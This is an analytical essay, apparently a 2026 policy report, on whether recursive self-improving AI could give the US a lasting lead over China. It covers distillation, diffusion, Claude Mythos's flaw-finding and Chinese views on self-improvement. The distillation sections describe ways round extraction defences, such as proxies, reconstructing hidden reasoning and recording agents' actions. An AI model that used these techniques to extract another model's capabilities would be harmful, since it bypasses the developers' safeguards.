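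In this model, the follower never catches up as long as its own research is slower than the leader's. Liang Wenfeng similarly warned in a 2024 interview that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work. Epoch AI notes that laboratories with more compute can test more ideas, and that modern language models and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute. This is a reason to expect *u* to stay below *v*.

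The gap takes time to settle at a new level. It gets nearly two-thirds of the way there in 1/*c* years, which is one year if *c* is 1 and two years if *c* is 0.5. The takeoff may be shorter than that. If the leader's research alone triples in speed, the gap grows from 0.5 to about 1.8 after a year, but the time lag grows only from six months to seven. Someone watching the lag in months would at first see little change while the leader pulled away in capability. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's speed would also keep rising, so the gap might never settle.

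### Whether leaders can cut followers off

American companies can try to make copying harder by hiding how their models reason, blocking customers who distil them, or keeping the best models for themselves. They had strong reasons to try by early 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically extracting skills from their models (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Roughly 13 million of these came from MiniMax, which focused on getting Claude to write software with little supervision.

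In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba, which targeted the models' skills in software engineering and long tasks. That month the FBI and two other American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

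The message counts come from Anthropic and do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. But Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, also thinks the practice is real. She told the US Senate that there was "strong evidence" of it (Toner, 2026).

Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Few Chinese researchers think it wrong to train on American models, because American companies built those models on data they took freely from the internet. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports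 that the Chinese government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The laboratories object to distillation without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, distinguishes this from authorised distillation.

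Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that let outsiders see the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges customers even when Claude detects attempted distillation and refuses to answer, which makes failed attempts expensive.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The defences may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, and the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

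The hidden reasoning may already be affecting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is having to deal with it, and suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, though it also attributes this to tighter limits on rented chips.

Followers can get round the defences in several ways. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through such intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically.

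Coding ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. When a customer's software uses Claude to write a program, many of Claude's actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's computer. The customer can record these actions even if Claude's reasoning is hidden. A Chinese laboratory with these records can test the code, keep what works and train its own models on it. AI research consists largely of writing software, so one of the most important skills for automating it is also one of the easiest to copy.

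Keeping a model internal protects it much better. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, or use it in their own research. The company gives up sales, but a model that speeds up its research may be worth more to it than those sales. Rivals would then have to rely on older models, published ideas, hiring and theft. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested that recursive self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies dependent on distillation will not have.

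A leader that withheld its best research models would use them to speed up its own work while making copying harder. In the illustrative model, that combination doubles the lag to 12 months, even if Chinese research also triples in speed.

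## The argument that wide adoption can outweigh a better model

A 12-month lag would matter less if national power did not depend on having the best model. Some analysts argue that countries gain from AI mainly through diffusion, its spread into factories, drones, robots and public services. On this view, a country one or two years behind at the frontier could still gain more from AI if it put its weaker models to better use.

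### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made a historical case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

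Ding attributes the American rise past Britain in the decades around 1900 to machine tools that made interchangeable parts. The tools spread from American gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, because American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt them to each new use. The United States became the leading economy even though it did not lead the world in science and Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. This was one of the cases Ding used to test many scholars' assumption that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

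Ding found that electricity also took decades to transform armies, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through spectacular new weapons. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his ChinAI newsletter's reply to Anthropic's paper on 2028, he suggests that AI may not affect national power for another ten years or more. If a country needs a decade to spread a technology through its economy, it loses little by getting it six months late.

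But Ding does not expect China to win on adoption, because he thinks it has a "diffusion deficit". Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has cloud giants such as Alibaba. He also argues that China's armed forces are well behind America's at using civilian technology and staff. If he is right, the United States could be ahead in both models and adoption.

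### China's other races

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China was running "several different AI races". In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he argued that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He granted that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

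China's strength in manufacturing helps most with physical products. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying such robots on assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. AI in robots and other machines is also a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

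Chan also notes that American companies lead in self-driving technology and make some of the best AI models for robots. China's advantage is in building the machines cheaply and in large numbers. His figures cover what China makes and funds, but they don't show that Chinese factories gain more from AI than American ones. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models abroad is even weaker evidence that China gains more. Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, but the productivity gain goes to Airbnb, an American company.

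In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that China hopes to win on applications. By his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, he writes, it will accept models one or two years behind America's and use smuggled chips and stolen methods to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. He imagines an American GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre while a Chinese equivalent of GPT-6 helps to run schools, factories and drones.

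Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, though two other analysts reached similar conclusions. It therefore shows how some informed Americans understand Chinese strategy, but is weak evidence of what Beijing has decided.

### How far adoption can make up for a weaker model

The strategy can work if further gains in capability stop being useful. Once a model can reliably spot faulty parts on a production line, a more capable one adds little. It can also work if better models remain more useful but the capability gap stays small enough for wider use to make up for it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are rapidly becoming commodities. The most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, which suggests that many customers can switch easily between leading models, at least for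 programming.

A simple calculation shows how adoption and capability trade off. Suppose that the share of a country's work done by AI is:

work done by AI = share of work that its AI can do × share of that work for which people use it

If the leader's AI can do 60% of all work and people use it for a quarter of that, AI does 15% of the country's work. If the follower's AI can do only 40% but people use it for half of that, AI does 20%. The follower is ahead because its adoption rate is twice the leader's, which outweighs the leader's 1.5-fold advantage in capability.

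Suppose automated research raises the share of work that the leader's AI can do to 90%, or 2.25 times the follower's 40%. If adoption doesn't change, AI will do 22.5% of the leader's work and 20% of the follower's. The follower can raise the share of its work done by AI by using AI more, but it can't exceed 40% without a better model.

People who expect a compounding lead add that some kinds of work matter far more than their share of the economy suggests. If only the leader's AI can design better chips, discover new materials or break into well-defended networks, wider use of a weaker model is no substitute. Anthropic argues that advanced AI will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI will widen leads in other technologies. Similarly, Alexander writes that if American models reached superintelligence first, China's advantage in robots and drones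 would no longer look so impressive.

Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models through faster adoption and cheap exports. It lists four fronts in the competition: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. But it ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract more users.

Anthropic and Ding also disagree about how quickly a country can use a new capability. Anthropic expects governments to field new military capabilities in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the AI's working environment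 and monitoring it. Ding expects an economy or an army to take far longer to make such changes.

This reply is less convincing for AI research itself. A laboratory can reorganise its staff without waiting for the rest of the economy, so AI research could speed up long before most factories or army units had adopted the same models. Ding acknowledges that recursive self-improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies, but says little about that case. Even if research did speed up, somebody would still have to build the new chips and weapons it made possible.

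### How a model lead becomes national power

Advocates of an American lead seldom explain how better models would become military or economic power. Aschenbrenner proposed a route through automated weapons research, and Sytsma modelled an economic one, but many arguments go straight from a better model to dominance. In September 2026, for example, Amodei warned that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, perhaps with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning "an incomplete link chain". To turn a better model into a drone force, a country also needs minerals, energy, factories, engineers and trained military units.

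Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks, "Lead in what?" One country could have the best AI model for mathematics while the other had better robots or cyber defences. He wants advocates to show that an advantage works outside a benchmark, can be used at scale, withstands the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release. He would count it as a serious strategic advantage if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through cyberspace and American systems could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them.

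Bauschard adds that a rival may react before the leading country has gained any power from its lead. He cites a 2025 report's warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States is unlikely to keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless the advantage is immediately decisive, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. It recommends building power stations, reviving manufacturing and helping companies and workers use AI. Even a contributor to the White House's "Winning the Race" plan says in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that nobody knows where the competition is heading, though he thinks it is probably better to arrive first.

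### What early access to Claude Mythos gave

Claude Mythos Preview is a test case for this argument. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

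Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the early users, Anthropic and about 50 partners, had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. They confirmed that 91% were real and that 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

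Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. The number was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down. Companies that used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster because companies can repair their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

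This supports the diffusion view. The better model found flaws faster than people could repair them, so the benefit depended on how well organisations could use what it found. But slow repairs also give attackers an opportunity. A few months of sole access to such a model could be enough for an agency to gain a lasting advantage, because it could exploit flaws that nobody else knew about and might stay inside a network after the owner repaired the original flaw.

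Anthropic gives this as a reason to worry about China getting there first. Ding thinks the concern has some validity because Chinese rules may require companies to report flaws to the government, though it is unclear whom the rules cover and how serious a flaw must be. He is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He also interprets Mozilla's experience as showing that many of its systems were already fairly secure.

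Chinese companies claimed to have caught up within months. In June researchers found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs with additional prompting, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. That month the Chinese security firm 360 claimed similar abilities for its own tool, and its chief executive said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands".

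In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published a comparison with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The figures below are Z.ai's own, and nobody had independently verified them when CNA reported them in *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
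| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos Preview, which scored 83.1% in April according to cyberwarrior76's *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*. If the figures are right, the American lead on this test lasted about four months. But the blogger describes CyberGym as a test of reproducing known flaws from descriptions, which is easier than finding new ones. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai also claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, some of them about 40 years old. The article adds that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

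The American lead in turning flaws into attacks lasted longer. Mythos 5 completed 72% more attack-development tasks than GLM-5.3 when given two hours and 90% more when given six, so extra time helped the American model more. GLM-5.3 may be closer to Mythos Preview, the model that started the scare, than to its successor, Mythos 5, but a country defending itself in August would have faced the newer model.

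A lead of a few months is therefore worth most where a country can act within weeks and the results last, as when it repairs its own networks or breaks into a rival's. It is worth much less in robotics, because building factories and training workers takes years, and a follower could have an equally good model before that work is done.

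## What Chinese officials, companies and researchers say about self-improving AI

Most people who predict a runaway lead are American, but China's response would depend partly on whether its government expects one too. If the government thought the first self-improving AI would decide the contest, it would have reason to pool its companies' chips, keep its best models secret and perhaps try to disrupt American research. It could accept a lag of several months and concentrate on putting AI to use if it expected steady progress.

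Chinese officials, companies and researchers talk about self-improving AI differently, partly because they have different audiences. Officials set national priorities, companies need to attract investors, and academics often need to show that their work serves the government's goals.

### Officials

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government called for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or just "general-purpose AI", which already describes ChatGPT. The government may therefore have made AGI an aim of national policy, or it may only have promised to keep improving a kind of product that exists.

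Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the phrase now means AGI. Qian accepts that readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI when Beijing used it in 2017. But in the 2026 plan, the drafters discuss "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) as a separate line of work, which would be odd if the two terms meant the same thing. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model is only one part of an AI system and the passage defines neither term. The drafters also left AGI out of the plan's executive summary.

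Even if Qian is right about the phrase, the passage is about agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems, not AI doing AI research. The drafters expect models to improve as companies put them to valuable uses.

In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, at a study session chaired by Xi Jinping. According to Qian, Zheng sees AGI as a machine that does more than process data: it senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to them. At a conference that July, Zheng described AI that takes a broad goal, breaks it into tasks, acts, and uses the results to refine its own behaviour. Such a machine would get better at its job, but not necessarily at designing its successor. Qian does not say how much of this Zheng told the Politburo.

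Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI so far at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He endorsed open-source AI and offered cooperation to developing countries. He also called for early warning of risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

On ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk writer, thought the speech made most sense if Beijing regards AI as a normal technology like the internet, which a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping it secure. Jordan Schneider, the host, used the same idea to explain why Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia chips. He reasoned that a government that expects AI to develop over decades can do without the chips until its own industry catches up.

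Schneider was wary of taking the speech at face value. It reminded him of Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, which promised openness to the world and came only weeks before a campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. He also thought Beijing could change its mind quickly if a Chinese model turned out to be as dangerous as Claude Mythos.

### Companies

Chinese executives talk about self-improvement more readily than officials do, but some of them mean something different by it than American laboratories do. In an interview, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a system with a "brain" that understands language and images, and hands and feet to act on the world. The system uses the results of each action as a training signal to modify its own model. Zhang gave the interview shortly before Z.ai went public, so he had a reason to sound ambitious.

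Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), Alibaba's chief executive, argues that AI cannot keep improving itself on a fixed collection of data, because any such collection, however large, contains only what people have already expressed. He expects that as AI spreads through the physical world, it will gain the chance to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data supply and redesign its models. American laboratories also hope AI will do these things, but they expect to achieve this mainly by automating programming. Wu's version depends on experience that AI can collect only as fast as people and machines put AI to use.

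Other Chinese companies describe a kind of AI self-improvement much closer to the American version. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Its researchers wrote in the article "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" that their MiniMax 2.7 model could update its memory and build up skills while running reinforcement learning experiments. The lessons it learned then fed back into its training.

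In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said developers could already see a practical way to achieve it (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

Z.ai said in September that it would put about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising towards its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That could be nearly $3 billion, although the sum also covers ordinary model development.

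None of these claims shows how much faster the companies' research has become. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, its engineers may still take as long as before to decide what to build and to find out whether it works. MiniMax also reported its own figure, and it has an incentive to impress investors and customers. American laboratories' figures for AI-written code have the same weaknesses.

### Researchers and the physical world

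Many senior Chinese scientists share Wu's view that AI needs experience of the physical world. Zhang Bo, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began working on embodied AI (AI with a robot body) in the 1980s. He expects AI to reach AGI in three stages: language models that interact with people, then AI agents that interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots that interact with the physical world. He believes most researchers have wrongly treated thinking as separate from the body and its surroundings.

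Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction at the final stage. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks embodied AI is crucial for machines to understand the physical world. But he expects large models to remain the foundation for everything else.

Qian concludes from statements like these that Chinese thinking favours a slower kind of self-improvement than the one Silicon Valley expects. In this version, a model takes in images and sound as well as text, and plans its actions using a "world model", which predicts how the surroundings will respond. A robot then acts, and the results improve the model. This is slower because a robot has to handle real objects in real time, whereas a computer can test new code in minutes and run thousands of tests at once. Companies have begun to build the parts of such a system. Alibaba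 and its affiliate Ant Group have both released models meant to control robots, and Ant described its own as a step towards AGI.

Qian thinks the shortage of chips helps explain why this view is popular. If automated programming were the main route to AGI, the shortage would be China's central problem. A theory in which robots and physical data matter more suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and a longer timetable would give China time to make better chips. The American theory likewise suits a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Qian suggests that in China scarcity, government priorities and sincere belief developed together, and she does not think either side is merely making excuses.

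Some Chinese scientists believe AI needs physical experience to reach human-level intelligence. This view is convenient for China, but it may still be true. If it is, an American loop that runs on software alone will at some point stop producing large gains, and China's factories and robots will become more valuable. If it isn't, these scientists are backing a slower physical loop, while the United States already has more chips for the faster one.

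It is hard to tell how many people hold the view, because Qian quotes prominent supporters but does not count them. She acknowledges that Chinese developers have no single plan. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats programming agents as central. Other influential figures care little about AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, for example, says China's aim is to solve practical problems of development.

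Qian also argues that the scientists have influenced the government. The Five-Year Plan pairs general-purpose models with industry-specific ones, much like the combination of "generalist and expert" AI that Zhou proposed in 2024. It also includes the swarms of agents that another leading scientist, Zhang Yaqin, promoted in 2025. But the government may also have influenced the scientists. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by presenting it as part of the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

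### Automated research under other names

Qian also argues that Chinese laboratories are already automating AI research without calling it recursive self-improvement. Her main example besides MiniMax is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it announced a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records directly back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented the work as research on "agentic capability" that would serve the government's targets for AI adoption.

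Qian doesn't think such laboratories are hiding anything. Automated programming saves time and money whatever a company believes about AGI, so a laboratory can build much of what Americans call recursive self-improvement without a theory about where it leads. She therefore warns against judging China's determination by how often its leaders mention AGI.

ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes changes to a model's design, training data or learning method, runs experiments, and uses the results to choose what to try next. In one test, it redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to one another. Its design gained 0.97 points on a standard benchmark, while a human's design gained 0.34, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

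That is a single result on one component. Xu Weixian, one of ASI-Evolve's developers, said that people always supply the purpose of an experiment and its core ideas. The system therefore automates the search for improvements, but researchers still decide where to search. American systems are also weakest at that part of the work.

Another project aimed directly at the chip shortage is AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that measures how well AI can speed up kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called such software an "essential ingredient" for China (Clark, in *Import AI 482*), because AI that writes faster kernels gets more computing out of the chips China already has. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On these results, a Chinese laboratory would do best to speed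 up its Huawei kernels with an American model, but it would have a domestic alternative in GLM-5.3 if it lost access.

On a broader test of AI research skills, Chinese models were much further behind. In the previous issue of the newsletter, Clark described FrontierML, which gives AI agents up to $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine learning tasks. With the full $200, a human researcher raised the average score by 66.1 points and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 raised it by 58.8. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, raised it by 29.6. If these scores reflect how useful the models are in a real laboratory, a Chinese company that relied on Kimi would get much less help than Anthropic gets from Claude. In the catch-up model, the time lag would then grow.

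### *The Last AI Built by Humans*

In September 2026, Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions adopted the American term "recursive self-improvement" in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*. They count a change as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

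The authors divide the path to self-improvement into five levels, by how much of the process the AI controls. CNA outlines the levels, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same scheme, which it attributes to Duan and colleagues.

| Level | What the AI controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Execution: it carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed |
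| 2 | Strategy: it chooses how to improve itself |
| 3 | Experience: it decides what new information or practice it needs |
| 4 | Adaptation: it adjusts to changes after its release |
| 5 | The improvement process: it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI, and its successors inherit them |

A high level in Duan and colleagues' scheme does not mean rapid progress. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its robotics system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. The system improves the skills that a robot uses, not the AI model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, treats a system's autonomy separately from the strength of the evidence that it is improving. The review's highest standard of evidence requires a verified gain in the system's ability to make improvements.

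Duan and colleagues make a similar distinction between "structural" and "effective" recursion. The terms suggest that a system with structural recursion can change how it improves itself, while one with effective recursion gets better at improving itself as a result. Only effective recursion could produce the compounding lead that American advocates expect.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* argues that automating parts of AI research could give a developer a competitive advantage by speeding up development and cutting labour and computing costs. This is weaker than the claim that whoever fully automates AI research first will stay ahead for good, because a rival that automated later could make the same savings. The paper gives no date for reaching the highest level of self-improvement. It also acknowledges that self-improvement may need enormous computing power and human supervision, and that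 it is pointless if building and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth. China's chip shortage would make it harder for Chinese developers to keep those costs below the successor's value.

The paper only partly fits Qian's account. The researchers think the path is relatively clear in software engineering and much harder in robotics and scientific discovery. Physical interaction may still come last, as Zhou Bowen expects, but they don't treat it as a condition for starting. The vocabulary has also changed quickly. Qian found that neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai Innovation Institute used the term "recursive self-improvement", but by the autumn researchers from ByteDance and two leading research institutions had used it in the paper's title.

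Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that an AI could not improve itself recursively unless it could also improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist, a co-founder of the policy lab where Qian works, noted that the paper describes a gradual handover from people to machines, so there may never be an obvious last human-built model. If she is right, there may also be no single threshold for one country to cross first.

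### Whether Chinese developers expect to catch up

Some of China's leading developers discussed the American lead on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing organised by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, warned colleagues against taking too much comfort from the success of Chinese open-weight models. He said that American companies keep most of their models closed and that "our gap might still be widening".

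Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that "already very optimistic". He said American companies had far more compute and could devote much of it to the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He said Chinese companies copy discoveries very quickly and often improve on them. But for that to happen, he said, China would have to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and find more business customers who pay well for AI. Above all, it would need people willing to work on unproven ideas.

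Yao said that pre-training is hard, but a Chinese team can be confident of mastering it within months because others have proved that it works. But few teams want to work on long-term memory or on models that keep learning after their release, Yao said, because nobody knows whether the attempt will succeed. When the moderator asked which company would probably introduce the next major approach, Yao chose OpenAI.

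This is an insider's case for the fast follower, including its limits. Tang was more hopeful about Chinese originality. He expected a major new approach to appear in 2026 because simply adding computing power was bringing too little improvement for its cost, and he hoped Z.ai would find it.

Yao also said AI had already begun to improve itself. As examples, he said that Claude had written 95% of the code for Anthropic's own Claude project and that Cursor retrained its models every few hours on data from its users. But he saw "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Lin thought progress in AI had been linear even when it felt explosive, because a small improvement in programming ability can produce a lot of extra value.

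In ChinaTalk's translation, none of the speakers says that self-improving AI in the United States might keep China from catching up. They talk about chips, customers and willingness to take risks. This is only weak evidence of what they believe, since ChinaTalk cut the discussion by half and the moderator didn't ask about a runaway lead. The conference also took place three months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

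### What Beijing believes and what its laboratories do

The official statements suggest that the Chinese government does not believe self-improving AI would give any country a runaway lead. They may be a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories do, because companies may build self-improving AI to save their engineers' time even if officials take little interest in it.

Beijing's decision to turn away American chips is better evidence of its beliefs than Xi's speech is. A country that is behind gains from openness and has little reason to announce a race, whatever its leaders think privately. Turning away the chips, however, deprives China of computing power, and that loss would be enormous if the next few years were decisive. The policy therefore suggests that Beijing expects a long contest, though Beijing might also fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time.

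MiniMax and Z.ai, however, are automating as much of their research as they can, and leading institutions now study recursive self-improvement by name. This matters more for the time lag than what officials believe, because automation speeds up Chinese research whether or not officials have a theory about it. Their beliefs would matter more if they led the government to pool the country's chips, as it does in *AI 2027*.

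The terms "AGI" and "self-improvement" have become fashionable, so counting mentions of them won't show whether the Chinese government has come to expect a runaway lead in AI. Chip purchases would be better evidence. If the government did expect such a lead, it would probably let Chinese companies buy every Nvidia chip they could get, and might direct the chips to one or two laboratories.

It would probably also stop companies from publishing their strongest models. ChinaTalk's staff considered a scenario in which the state takes over an exceptional model for its own use and lets the company release only a weakened version. Three of them gave it a 15% chance. If a company held back its best model without orders from the state, that would show it valued the model more for doing research than as a product.

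If the laboratories are pursuing self-improvement while Beijing remains unconvinced, the change should appear inside the companies rather than in national policy. They would move compute from serving customers to experiments that AI designs and runs, reversing the pattern Lin described in January. Z.ai could clarify its intentions by publishing how much of its new money goes to the self-training system. The most useful evidence would come from a Chinese laboratory that gave similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents and compared how long they took.

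## How strongly AI speeds up AI research

American AI labs have published a lot about how they use AI in research, but most of their figures measure how much of the work AI does. The dispute about a runaway lead depends on how much faster models improve as a result, and on whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows after an initial burst.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine these two possibilities in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with a toy model of a laboratory whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

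Further improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the next doubling takes only three papers instead of six, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

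Which of these happens depends on the returns to software research, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^*r*

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workers gives the change in speed:

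time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | Effort for a doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for a doubling, compared with the previous one | Length of the fifth doubling if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 98 days |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 60 days |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 days |
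| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 19 days |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 7.5 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 5 days |

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is a software intelligence explosion. There must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so *r* will eventually fall as software approaches it. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

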